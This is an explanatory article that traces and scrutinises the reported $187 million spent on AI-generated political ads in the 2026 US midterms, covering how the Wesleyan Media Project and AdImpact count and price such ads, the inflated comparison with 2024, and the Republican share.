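# The $187 million spent on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms

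## The $187 million figure and where it comes from

Advertisers spent about $187 million showing Americans AI-generated political ads in the 2026 midterm elections, according to a figure published nine days after the vote by Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers the news business. An AI-generated ad is one made or altered, wholly or in part, with generative AI, which is software that produces pictures, video or speech on request. Nieman Lab put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and traced 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The total excludes the cost of making the ads, which was probably much lower.

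### The elections and who advertises in them

Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term. On November 3, 2026, voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and 36 governorships, deciding which party would control Congress for the rest of Donald Trump's term. Advertising starts long before the vote. An election cycle is the two years that end with a federal election, so the 2026 cycle began in January 2025 and included the primaries, where each party picks its candidates, and the general election.

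AdImpact, a commercial firm that tracks political ads, put all political advertising in the cycle at more than $12 billion. Greenwood (2026) reported in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* that no midterm had outspent a presidential cycle before. The $187 million is about 1.6% of AdImpact's total. This share is rough, since the two figures may come from different trackers that cover different things, but it shows that AI-generated ads, though new and visible, were a small part of the campaign's advertising budget.

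An ad's sponsor is whoever pays to show it. Some sponsors are candidates, whose campaigns may legally accept only a limited amount from each donor. Others are party committees, the parties' official campaign arms, such as the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the Senate. All other sponsors are outside groups. The best known are super PACs, political action committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate that spending with a candidate. Nonprofits also buy political ads, and many do not have to name their donors.

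Outside groups can spend far more on ads than the candidate they support, so "campaign spending" can be a loose term for the money spent on a race. Advertisers put more than $112 million into the Texas Senate race between September 8 and 27, 2026, and outside groups supplied 82.5% of it, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). The project, based at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, tracks US political advertising. The Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, bought almost no ads himself in those weeks, though he coordinated about $800,000 of spending with his party.

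### What makes an ad AI-generated

A generative video tool turns a typed description or an uploaded photograph into a short clip of a scene nobody filmed. Related tools copy a voice from a recording, so a person's likeness can deliver a script the person never read. An editor then combines the clips with captions, music and often some real footage. Political consultants could always hire an actor or an animator. The main changes are in price and realism. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, said that an information operation of a quality impossible in 2016 is now "super, super cheap" to run.

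Early in 2026, ahead of the Texas primaries, The Texas Tribune (2026) found candidates using AI to mock opponents and dramatize their attacks. By June, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described ads with AI-made clips and images as "everywhere", often showing a rival candidate in a compromising scene that never took place.

Ads of that last kind are deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic video, images or audio that show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one from the NRSC, a video that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, never filmed. In it, he appears to stand before a Texas flag and call radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat.

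Definitions of "deepfake" differ. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes one as usually a "deceptive" image or video of a real person. The Southern Maryland Chronicle's (2026) definition requires only that AI has turned the person's image into something unreal, whether or not it fools anyone. The difference matters for an ad by Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, which put Talarico in an outfit like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and had him sing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Few viewers would be likely to mistake this for real footage, but it shows a real man doing something he did not do, so it fits the wider definition. That definition is more useful for counting because it does not depend on guessing what viewers believed.

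Many AI-generated ads use AI to make a crowd, a street scene or a cartoon villain rather than a deepfake, so the $187 million is not all spending on fake depictions of candidates. The Wesleyan project's category is even wider, covering ads "generated or enhanced" with AI tools. Because sponsors buy time for whole ads, a total based on that category would include the full placement cost of a 30-second spot with only one AI-made shot.

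Sponsors bought airtime and online placement. The Wesleyan Media Project adds up what sponsors spend on a race across broadcast television, streaming, Meta, Google, Snapchat and X. Such totals leave out attention that nobody paid for. If a group posts a video on its own account and supporters share it, the video can reach a huge audience at almost no placement cost. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the Citizens for Sanity ad drew millions of views online, but a view count does not show what the group spent. Likewise, the $187 million does not show how many people saw AI-generated ads.

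### Following the credit line

Andrew Deck published *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) on November 12 in "What We're Reading", a column in which Nieman Lab's staff point readers to stories elsewhere. Its two sentences of text give the dollar total, the comparison with 2024 and the 90% share. Deck credited "Poynter / Loreben Tuquero" and did not investigate the spending himself.

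The Poynter Institute is a journalism school and research organization in Florida that owns the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Tuquero covers AI and misinformation there, so the credit makes sense. However, the link that Deck attached to "$187 million" does not work, because it contains part of an unrelated sentence instead of a web address. Web and news searches return no November article by Tuquero with the figure, on Poynter's site or PolitiFact's. Her article on the Talarico ads is from June 22, too early to be the source of a post-election total.

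Deck did not name whoever counted the ads. Without Tuquero's article, there is no way to check whom she credited for each of the three numbers or how she qualified them.

### Who probably did the counting

The Wesleyan Media Project is by far the most likely source, since it had been publishing a running total of this kind since the spring. *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) gave the first total, at least $19.7 million, on May 28. By September 4 the total was just under $80 million for at least 164 ads, up from 33 ads in May, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). Two of the project's researchers still used the $80 million figure in early October in a Salon article, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026). By mid-October the total had reached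 at least $137 million for 220 ads, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

To reach $187 million by Election Day, the count would have had to rise by another $50 million in under three weeks, after rising by about $57 million in the six weeks before. That faster pace is believable because advertisers spend more in the last weeks of a campaign. Some of the growth may also be older spending. When researchers find an AI-generated ad that has been running since August, they add the August spending to the total only then.

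The comparison with 2024 is a better clue to the source. Xinhua gave the project's figure for AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle as $50,000. $187 million is 3,740 times that, which fits "more than 3,000 times". The October total would have given 2,740, so nobody simply copied the multiple from the October coverage. Another tracker, such as AdImpact, could have produced the $187 million, but its 2024 figure would also have to be about $62,000 or less for the multiple to be right. Two trackers are unlikely to have arrived independently at such a small 2024 figure.

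As of late November, the Wesleyan Media Project had not published a post-election release containing the $187 million figure. The newest item on its page of 2026 election releases was from October 30 and covered government ethics as a theme in ads. A reporter could still have taken a newer total from the project's catalog of AI-generated ads, which the project said in September it was continuing to update, or asked the project for one. The attribution to Wesleyan is therefore an inference from the running totals and the arithmetic.

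If the inference is right, Nieman Lab left out some of what the project said. The project called its May total "surely an undercount" and its October total "almost certainly" low, because AI is hard to detect in a finished ad. Deck gave the $187 million figure without a caveat and changed "generated or enhanced" to "AI-generated". The headline also attributes the spending to "political campaigns", as does *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), an October article in Fortune. Party committees and outside groups buy these ads too, so a reader who takes the headline literally will wrongly think candidates paid for all of them.

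Deck gave the 90% as Republican-affiliated groups' share of the ads. That does not mean they spent 90% of the money, or about $168 million, because one heavily promoted ad can cost more to show than dozens of small ones.

The figure is still plausible, because it fits the trend in an established academic count. If it is wrong, it is most likely too low. But most readers saw it in a two-sentence summary of an article they could not click through to.

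### Other sums that get mixed up with it

AI companies and their allies were also spending heavily on elections in the same months, and that spending is easy to confuse with spending on AI-generated ads. By mid-July, super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, in a report carried by the Ohio public radio station WYSU (2026). The final total will be higher because this figure predates the autumn campaign.

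The money comes largely from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First Action, which disagree about how far the government should regulate AI. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Public First Action has received money from Anthropic. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued to Fortune (2026) that both networks care less about voters than about sitting politicians. He said Leading the Future wants lawmakers to know that it will target anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First Action wants them to know that it will back those who push for regulation. Both could pursue these aims with ads that are not made with AI and do not mention it.

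Ads about AI are another separate category. Data centers, the large computing sites on which AI systems run, have become a political issue of their own, and opponents of a planned one demonstrated at the Utah state capitol in May. Voters have also grown uneasy about what AI will do to jobs and energy bills. There are fewer good figures for spending on these ads. The closest available to a current total is from WYSU, which put spending drawn by support for and opposition to AI at tens of millions of dollars during the cycle. That figure is imprecise because it seems to include the industry super PACs' money and does not separate out ads about data centers.

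The three totals overlap because each is based on a different property of an ad. The $187 million covers ads based on how they were made, the industry total on who paid for them, and the data-center total on their subject. If a super PAC with AI-company donors bought time for an AI-generated video of a candidate cutting the ribbon at an unpopular data center, that spending would belong in all three totals, so adding them would count it more than once.

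The $187 million covers only ads, so it also leaves out most of what political groups do with AI. Run for Something, a left-wing advocacy group, has launched CampSight, a platform that tracks how chatbots describe candidates and issues and recommends ways to change those descriptions. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources chatbots cite most. Its executive director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic that campaigns were now competing for "the AI vote". Xinhua described a small industry emerging to advise them on it.

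## How AI-generated ads are identified and priced

The $187 million seems to come from a running total produced by the Wesleyan Media Project and AdImpact. The project decides which ads count as AI-generated, AdImpact estimates what sponsors paid to show each one, and the project adds up the estimates.

The project began in 2010 as the successor to the Wisconsin Advertising Project, which had closed the year before. Three political scientists direct it: Erika Franklin Fowler at Wesleyan, Michael Franz at Bowdoin College and Travis Ridout at Washington State University. Student assistants help with coding, which means watching ads and recording what is in them. The project had long tracked which issues ads mention, but it began counting AI-generated ads in 2026.

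AdImpact's customers can search a catalog of ads, read transcripts and compare spending across television and streaming, according to the product menu on AdImpact's *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds*. The project takes its 2025–26 advertising data from AdImpact, so the two trackers are not independent. If AdImpact missed an ad, the project would have no spending estimate for it.

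### How an ad gets on the list

The project set out its rules on September 4 in the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). An ad needs to meet only one of these conditions:

- It carries an AI disclaimer.
- News media or AdImpact have reported that it contains AI-generated or AI-enhanced content.
- The project's coders flag it as likely to contain AI, and the team then confirms this.

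Disclaimers are the easiest evidence to use, because researchers can search for them. But no federal rule requires them, and by October barely a quarter of the ads on the list had one.

News reports fill part of the gap, but reporters do not pick ads at random. An AI-made attack on a Senate candidate in Texas is far more likely to make the news than an AI-made sunset in an ad for a safe House seat. The project also appears to accept these reports without confirming them, since its rules describe the team confirming only ads that its own coders flagged.

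The coders can catch ads that nobody has labeled or written about, as long as the AI is visible. In May, Franz cited an easy case, an ad from the Maine governor's race in which a Republican candidate holds a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. He said the project misses "less obvious uses of AI", and NBC News' *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries* described video generators that had advanced from crude clips to footage that viewers must inspect closely to recognize as synthetic. The project did not explain in its May or September release how it confirms a coder's suspicion. It might ask the sponsor, run detection software or look again.

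The search for AI-generated ads widened during the year. When the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first count on May 28, its coders had only just started looking for AI and had not caught up with ads shown through May 24. That count relied mainly on disclaimers, press reports and AdImpact's reports, though the project also watched for deepfakes. By September it was looking for AI visuals of any kind. The number of listed ads without a disclaimer rose from about 17 in May to about 160 in October, so most of the additions must have come from press reports, AdImpact or the coders.

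### How AdImpact's estimates turn the list into dollars

The project counts AI-generated ads on broadcast television, connected TV and digital platforms. Connected TV covers streaming to a television set through a device such as an Apple TV or PlayStation, a set-top box or a smart TV app. Digital covers Meta, Google, Snapchat and X. The same YouTube ad counts as connected TV in a smart TV's app and presumably as digital on a phone. This does not change the total, because the project adds the media together.

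The count of AI-generated ads may not cover cable or radio. The project includes both in its totals for all political advertising, but it mentions only broadcast television, connected TV and digital when it describes the AI count. Even if the count covers radio, coders watching for AI visuals would miss a radio ad with a cloned voice.

For each ad on the list, the project uses AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent to show it. The project says its cost figures follow "AdImpact's methodology" but does not describe it. Some of the data for such estimates is public. US broadcasters must post records of political ad sales, including prices, in online files hosted by the Federal Communications Commission. Meta and Google publish libraries of political ads that give spending in ranges. Streaming services have no equivalent duty, so trackers must rely more on their own observations and typical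 prices. AdImpact's connected-TV figures are therefore probably less certain than its broadcast figures, but the project gives no margin of error for its AI totals.

Pricing a single ad is also harder than pricing a sponsor's whole campaign. A station's sales record usually shows what a sponsor paid for airtime but not which ad ran in each slot, so the tracker has to match the purchase to a log of what the station showed. If a super PAC buys $1 million of airtime and alternates evenly between an AI-generated ad and an ordinary one, about $500,000 should be assigned to each. A mistake in the log would shift money from one ad to the other, making the total for AI ads wrong without changing the super PAC's total.

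### The running total

The project has published three totals. Deck's figure from November would make a fourth.

| Published | Ads identified | Estimated spending | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | about $488,000 |
| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | about $623,000 |
| November 12 (Deck) | not given | $187 million | unknown |

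Without an ad count for November, the last average per ad could be anywhere in a wide range. If the project found no more ads after October, the average would be $850,000. If the average stayed at its October level, the list would have grown to about 300 ads.

The average fell over the summer, probably because the coders began to find ads that had drawn no press attention and had less money behind them. It rose again in the fall. Between the September and October counts, the list grew by 56 ads and about $57 million in spending. If all that money had gone to the added ads, they would have cost an average of about $1 million each to show, twice the September average. Some may have cost that much, since advertising in a close Senate race is expensive, but sponsors probably also kept paying to show ads already on the list.

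The totals alone don't show how much each of these causes contributed. For example, a list might begin with one ad and $1 million of spending. A month later, its sponsor has spent another $400,000 on it, a rival has spent $300,000 on a new AI-generated ad, and the coders have recognized AI in an old ad that ran all summer for $500,000. The total has risen by $1.2 million to $2.2 million, but sponsors spent only $700,000 of that increase during the month. The average per ad has fallen from $1 million to about $733,000, although no sponsor cut spending.

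The directors' Salon article still put the total at $80 million nine days before the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put it at $137 million. Sponsors almost certainly did not spend $57 million on AI-generated ads in nine days. The article most likely used the September count.

The dates when ads first ran are better evidence that use was growing, because they don't depend on when researchers found the ads. Ridout said in May that 20 of the 33 ads then on the list had premiered since the beginning of April. But a team that has just started looking may be more likely to notice recent ads than old ones.

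Political advertising as a whole was growing too. The Wesleyan Media Project's total for House, Senate and governor's races was just under $2 billion in late May, and AI-generated ads equaled about 1% of that. All political ad spending had reached almost $3 billion by August 9, according to the project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), and it passed $7 billion in late October. AI-generated ads made up at most 2.7% of spending in early September, about 2% or a little more in mid-October, and at most 2.7% by Election Day. These shares are higher than the 1.6% based on AdImpact's $12 billion because the project's totals are smaller. The comparison is loose, since the AI list includes some issue ads and the totals may not cover exactly the same contests, but it suggests that the share roughly doubled after May and then leveled off. If so, much of the fall's growth in AI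 spending came from the usual increase in advertising before an election.

### Whether the $187 million belongs to the series

The attribution to Wesleyan is still an inference, but the timing supports it. Rogelberg reported that the October count ran through October 11, which leaves 23 days before the election for the last $50 million, slightly more than the publication dates imply. That is about $2.2 million a day, compared with about $1.5 million a day between the September and October counts, if the September count ran up to its publication date.

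Senate advertising was still rising in most of the top races in late October, which fits the faster pace. In Iowa it rose from $42 million in the two weeks to October 11 to $65 million in the next two, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). In Kansas it nearly tripled, from $12 million to $34 million. But pro-Republican spending dropped considerably in Georgia and North Carolina, and in Texas it fell from about $70 million to $60 million. Since Republican sponsors bought most of the AI-generated ads, those declines would have kept the count lower. The total could still have reached $187 million through spending elsewhere and ads discovered late.

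Deck's statement that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups is harder to reconcile with the project's October figure of 81%. To reach 90%, the list would have had to gain roughly 200 ads in a few weeks, all of them Republican, after taking all year to reach 220. A 90% share of spending is much easier to reach, because the Republican share was already 88% in October. Republican sponsors would have had to pay for about $48 million of the last $50 million, which is a lot but possible. The most likely explanation is that the 90% was originally a share of spending and became a share of ads somewhere between the tracker and Nieman Lab. If Deck's wording is right, the case for Wesleyan as the source is weaker.

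### Errors in both directions

The project acknowledges that it undercounts AI use. Political professionals use AI to draft scripts and produce voiceovers, as Greenwood noted, but coders can't see either use in an ad. The list is also likely to miss the most convincing AI visuals. If an unlabeled AI-made shot looks like ordinary footage and no journalist asks about it, the ad has no obvious way onto the list. The 34 states where the project had found AI-generated ads by October are therefore a minimum.

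A press count provides a rough check on the Wesleyan list. Political Bytes' *AI-Generated Political Ads Raise Disclosure Concerns Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported in March that at least 15 campaign ads with AI-generated content had run since November. The site, which describes itself as an "AI-powered newsroom", seems to have taken the number from the NBC News article. The Wesleyan list in May had only 13 ads that premiered before April, even though it covered the cycle from January 2025.

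The journalists found more ads in five months than the academics found in fifteen, probably because the two groups used different definitions. A reporter can count any video a campaign releases, while the Wesleyan list draws on ads for which AdImpact has estimated spending. The academics may also have missed a few. The press count didn't include a spending total, so it can't replace the $187 million figure.

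Mistakes can also push the total up. A news report might wrongly describe real footage as AI-generated, or a cautious sponsor might add a disclaimer to an ad that hardly needs one. Such mistakes are probably rare compared with the ads the project misses, but wrongly including one heavily promoted ad could add millions of dollars. The project has not published an error rate.

Partial use is a bigger problem when the total is read as a measure of how much AI content voters saw. The rules set no minimum amount of AI, and Rogelberg described uses ranging from replacing stock footage, such as a handshake, to creating a candidate's likeness. If a 30-second ad cost $600,000 to show, close to the October average, and its only AI-made shot was a two-second handshake, AI filled one-fifteenth of the screen time, worth $40,000. The total would still include the full $600,000, as it would for a 30-second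 deepfake. Correcting for this would require timing the AI-made footage in every ad on the list. The project has not published such a measurement, so it is unclear how much of the $187 million went to showing AI-made footage.

The same amount of money also buys different amounts of airtime for different advertisers. Federal law entitles candidates to a television station's lowest rates in the 60 days before a general election, but outside groups don't get this discount. Republicans relied more on outside groups in 2026, so they paid more per ad. *Republicans are flooding Senate races with ad money, but paying a premium* (Wright, 2026) reported that Democrats were getting more for their money in several key Senate battlegrounds. In the two weeks to October 11, pro-Republican advertisers spent 36% more than pro-Democratic ones on Senate races but got only 20% more broadcast spots. The spending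 figures include other media, so the comparison is approximate. Because most AI-generated ads were Republican, the $187 million probably bought fewer showings than it would have if split evenly between the parties.

The same video can spread through both paid promotion and free sharing, but the total leaves out free sharing. PolitiFact reported that over several days, Citizens for Sanity posted six videos with AI-generated content mocking Talarico. Any money the group spent promoting them on Meta or X could enter AdImpact's estimates, but views from followers sharing them would add nothing.

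## Why spending was so much higher than in 2024

Deck's multiple of more than 3,000 is so large mainly because the 2024 total was close to zero. Sponsors did spend far more on AI-generated ads in 2026, but the multiple is a poor measure of the increase because finding one missed ad from 2024 could cut it by 90%.

### The 2024 baseline

Greenwood and Rogelberg both reported the Wesleyan Media Project's 2024 total as less than $50,000. That figure fits Deck's multiple, but it is only an upper limit. The $187 million spent in 2026 is 3,740 times $50,000, but it would be 9,350 times the 2024 total if sponsors had spent only $20,000 that year.

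Even $50,000 is very little for political advertising. *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a group called Make Oklahoma Great Again spent over $200,000 on television time for a single AI-generated ad in the 2026 race for governor. That is at least four times what the project found nationwide in 2024.

Because the 2024 total is so small, one missed ad would greatly change the multiple. Suppose the project overlooked a 2024 ad that cost $500,000 to show, less than the average for the ads on its October 2026 list. Adding it would raise the 2024 total from $50,000 to $550,000 and cut the multiple from 3,740 to 340. The increase in dollars would barely change, from $186.95 million to $186.45 million.

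The project may have missed an ad of this kind. In July 2023, Politico reported that Never Back Down, a super PAC backing Ron DeSantis for president, was putting at least $1 million behind an Iowa ad that used an AI-generated copy of Donald Trump's voice. July 2023 falls within the 2024 election cycle, and a news report is enough to put an ad on the project's 2026 list. If the group spent the $1 million as planned, this ad alone would reduce the multiple to about 180. The ad's apparent absence from the 2024 figure suggests the project did not apply its 2026 rules to the whole earlier cycle. The figure might also cover only ads shown in 2024.

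Greenwood and Rogelberg did not name the ads behind the 2024 figure or explain how the Wesleyan Media Project looked for them. The project described its AI tracking as "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, so its 2024 search was probably less thorough than the one in 2026.

The project also changed its data supplier. Its 2024 television figures came from another tracking firm, Vivvix CMAG, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump and Harris Even in TV Ad Spots This Past Week* (2024). They covered local broadcast, national cable and national network ads. The 2026 AI count includes streaming and online ads, which together made up about 40% of the spending that the Wesleyan Media Project tracked in House, Senate and governor's races through August 9. If the 2024 AI figure uses only television data, it leaves out any AI-generated ads that ran only online.

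Still, better searching can't explain most of the increase. In May 2026, when the project's coders had barely started and more than five months of the campaign were left, the count had already reached $19.7 million, about 400 times the 2024 figure. If the true increase were only tenfold, sponsors would have spent $18.7 million on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle, and the project would have missed almost all of it. That is unlikely, given how closely reporters were watching for AI that year.

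The general growth of political advertising explains even less of the increase. Greenwood reported that AdImpact's total for 2026 was 8% higher than for 2024. If spending on AI-generated ads had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from $50,000 to $54,000.

### AI in the 2024 campaign

People used AI in many ways in the 2024 campaign, but few involved buying an ad. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall in an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice. A New Orleans street magician made the audio, which he said took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to Tuquero's *‘Not the AI election’* (2024). Within days, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. The political consultant who had hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, though a jury acquitted him in 2025.

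Other campaigns tried chatbots. Three presidential candidates, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters AI versions of themselves, according to the Social Science Research Council. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy bots, and Kennedy's came back with a different AI provider. Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic robocaller. All four candidates lost, but their experiments got a lot of press coverage.

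Supporters also shared AI-generated images for free. After Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitians in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, AI images about the claim spread widely online. A count of paid ads would exclude these images, so voters could have seen a fair amount of AI-generated material in 2024 even though the spending total was low.

Even so, the 2024 election did not bring the surge in AI misinformation that many experts had feared, according to a December 2024 article by Tuquero, the reporter whom Deck credits for the $187 million figure. Paul Barrett of New York University told her that it "was not 'the AI election'" and that people had not needed generative AI to mislead voters. Much of the viral misinformation was plain text, or real footage that had been deceptively edited or taken out of context. Tuquero was assessing misinformation rather than ad budgets, but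 the low spending on AI ads in 2024 fits her conclusion.

Restrictions by technology companies probably limited some uses of AI. OpenAI banned political campaigns from using its services and blocked its image generator from depicting real people. Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads. Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that such precautions seemed to have worked. But The Washington Post got ChatGPT to write campaign messages aimed at specific groups of voters despite OpenAI's ban.

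Evidence from Wisconsin also suggests that few ads used AI. The state had begun requiring sponsors to disclose AI, with a $1,000 penalty for failing to do so. Steve Lavin told PBS Wisconsin that he had not seen or heard any ads with the disclaimer since the law took effect. But sponsors could have ignored the law. Mike Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, said in the same program that violations were "extremely hard to police", partly because a broadcaster can't easily tell whether a video or script came from AI.

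Some politicians saw AI as a liability in 2024, when a campaign that used it risked drawing attention to the technology itself. After a state House challenger named Cook used AI in his campaign, the Republican incumbent, Steven Sainz, accused him of hiding behind "what amounts to a robot" and said he was not using AI himself (Fortune, 2024). Ridout told Rogelberg that campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they worry about the ethics and about how their own party's voters will react.

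### Better video and more willing campaigns

Voice cloning was already cheap and convincing in 2024, as the robocall showed, so it explains little of the later rise in spending. Video generation improved much more. OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024 but did not release it publicly until December, a month after the election. In May 2025, Google released Veo 3, which could generate video with speech and other sound. By the time most 2026 campaigns were planning their ads, a consultant could produce video of a candidate talking or a crowded street from a written description.

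AI-generated material had become hard to spot. Fowler, who monitors political ads professionally, said of some uses of AI that "if there wasn't a disclaimer on the ad, it would be hard to know". In the same New York Times interview, quoted by Wilkins, she said the rise of AI had surprised the project's own researchers. Better quality matters most for routine shots, such as a worried family at a kitchen table. An ad-maker won't use an AI-generated version if the hands look wrong, but will if it passes for stock footage.

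Political professionals were also getting used to AI. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83% said they used it for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier, and nearly half used it several times a day, Greenwood reported. Much of this use is drafting and data analysis that viewers never see, but a consultant who already writes scripts with AI can more easily start using it to make the visuals.

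AI-generated ads spread even though more states were regulating them, so looser state laws do not explain the rise in spending. Around the time of the 2024 race, 16 states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. By October 2026, 30 states required some kind of disclaimer on political ads with AI content.

### What AI saves on production

Sponsors have published very little about what they paid to make AI-generated ads for the midterms. Their spending reports rarely list production costs separately, because a campaign often pays one consulting firm for both production and airtime. The Biden robocall has a documented price of $1, but it was a short piece of audio rather than a finished ad.

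A better comparison comes from outside politics. During the NBA Finals in June 2025, Kalshi, a company that lets people bet on future events, aired an AI-generated commercial that reportedly cost about $2,000 to make. Its creator, the filmmaker PJ Accetturo, said the work took one person two or three days and cost 95% less than a traditional ad, which implies about $40,000 for a filmed version. Accetturo makes AI commercials professionally, so he had a reason to emphasize the savings. A simple filmed political ad, with a candidate talking to the camera, can also cost much less than $40,000.

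If his figures are roughly right, the savings are small next to the cost of airtime. In October, the average ad on the Wesleyan list had cost about $623,000 to show. Making it for $2,000 instead of $40,000 would have cut the total cost of making and showing it by about 6%, and a super PAC that could afford the airtime could also have afforded a film crew.

The savings matter more to small campaigns. For a local candidate who spends $20,000 on airtime, the same change in production cost would cut the total for production and airtime from $60,000 to $22,000. Cook, the state House challenger, said in 2024 that the time and money he saved with AI let him meet more voters in person, and that he and his wife had knocked on 4,500 doors. But small campaigns account for little of the $187 million because they buy little airtime.

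For large sponsors, speed probably matters more than the savings. Greenwood noted that campaigns and ad-makers often work to tight deadlines set by the election calendar. A filmed ad needs a location, a crew and usually actors, while an editor can generate a new scene with AI and replace it if the message changes. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there are no good published turnaround times for AI-generated ads in the midterms.

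AI can also produce scenes that were hard to make before even with a large budget, such as a candidate reading out an attack on himself. No candidate would film that for an opponent, and viewers would usually notice an impersonator. This helps explain why groups with ample budgets used AI for deepfakes as well as for cheap background shots.

Sponsors would therefore probably have spent most of the $187 million on airtime anyway and filled it with conventional ads. The exceptions are small campaigns that could not otherwise have made an ad, and groups that spent more because they thought an AI-generated ad was unusually effective.

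### The share of all political advertising

AdImpact's final total for political advertising in the 2026 cycle was $12.06 billion, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026), which quoted CNBC. AI-generated ads made up about 1.6% of that, or roughly $1 in every $64, up from less than $1 in every $220,000 in 2024. The rise in share, about 1.6 percentage points, is a better measure than the multiple because finding another 2024 ad would hardly change the rise.

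The 1.6% figure probably slightly understates how common AI was in the major races, because the $12.06 billion total includes contests and media that the AI count may not cover well. Downballot races alone account for $3.02 billion. In Greenwood's breakdown of AdImpact's data, House races account for $2.4 billion, Senate races for nearly $3.4 billion and governors' races for $2.6 billion, or about $8.4 billion in total.

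About 86% of the spending that the Wesleyan project tracked in these races through August 9 went to the three media in the AI count. Applying that percentage to $8.4 billion gives a rough estimate of about $7.2 billion for those three media.

| Compared with | Total spending | AI-generated share |
|---|---|---|
| All political advertising | $12.06 billion | 1.6% |
| House, Senate and governor's races, all media | about $8.4 billion | 2.2% |
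| The same races, only the media in the AI count | about $7.2 billion | 2.6% |

The last row is calculated as if sponsors divided their money among media in the fall much as they had through early August, and as if all the AI-generated ads were for these races. The Wesleyan list includes some issue ads, and removing them would lower the share. A fair estimate is 2% to 3%, not counting ads the trackers missed.

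AI-generated ads accounted for about 2% of all midterm ad spending by October, but Wilkins wrote that month that they had taken "nearly a quarter." He divided the $137 million in the project's October count by $565 million, a figure from a March release that covered only House and Senate races. Total spending was far higher by October.

Advertisers also show little sign of a last-minute switch to AI. They spent $4.01 billion on political ads in October, or about $129 million a day, according to AdImpact figures reported in *Republicans pour billions into ads amid midterm wipeout fears* (Cameron, 2026). At that rate, they would have spent about $3 billion in the last 23 days of the campaign. The total for AI-generated ads rose by about $50 million in those 23 days, which is 1.7% of the $3 billion and close to AI's share for the whole cycle.

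Cameron reported that sponsors had spent $173 million on ads discussing data centers, nearly as much as on AI-generated ads. The data center figure is well above the "tens of millions" WYSU reported for AI-related election spending. Sponsors also spent more than $191 million in the first nine months of 2026 on ads about utility and energy bills, and over $800 million on ads about affordability.

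## Why most of the ads came from Republican sponsors

Republican sponsors probably paid for about 90% of the $187 million and ran a little over 80% of the ads. Deck reported the 90% as a share of ads. However, the earlier Wesleyan counts tallied ads and spending separately, and the figure fits them much better as a share of spending.

| Count | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Democratic share of ads | Democratic share of spending |
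|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 70% | not given | 18% | not given |
| September | 80% | 83% | 11% | 14% |
| October | 81% | 88% | 12% | at most 12% |

The last figure in the table is what remains after subtracting the Republican share, so some of it belongs to sponsors outside both parties.

Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 131 Republican ads in September and 178 in October, so Republicans sponsored about 47 of the 56 ads added between the two counts, or 84%. Their spending rose from about $66 million to $121 million, which was 95% of the increase in total spending. If the last $50 million split the same way, Republican sponsors would finish with 90% of the $187 million. If the last ads added split as those 56 did, Republicans would finish with about 82% of the ads. These projections start from rounded percentages, but they strengthen the suspicion that the 90% was originally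 a share of spending.

The remaining 7% of ads in October came from independent candidates or from groups advertising on "ostensibly non-partisan issues", as Greenwood put it. The Wesleyan Media Project includes "true issue ads" in this group, meaning ads that argue for a position without backing a candidate. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) mentions Andrew Cuomo's AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani. Those would also belong in this group if the list covers city elections, because Cuomo ended the 2025 race for mayor of New York as an independent. In September the group made up 9% of the ads on the list but 3% of the spending, or roughly $160,000 per ad.

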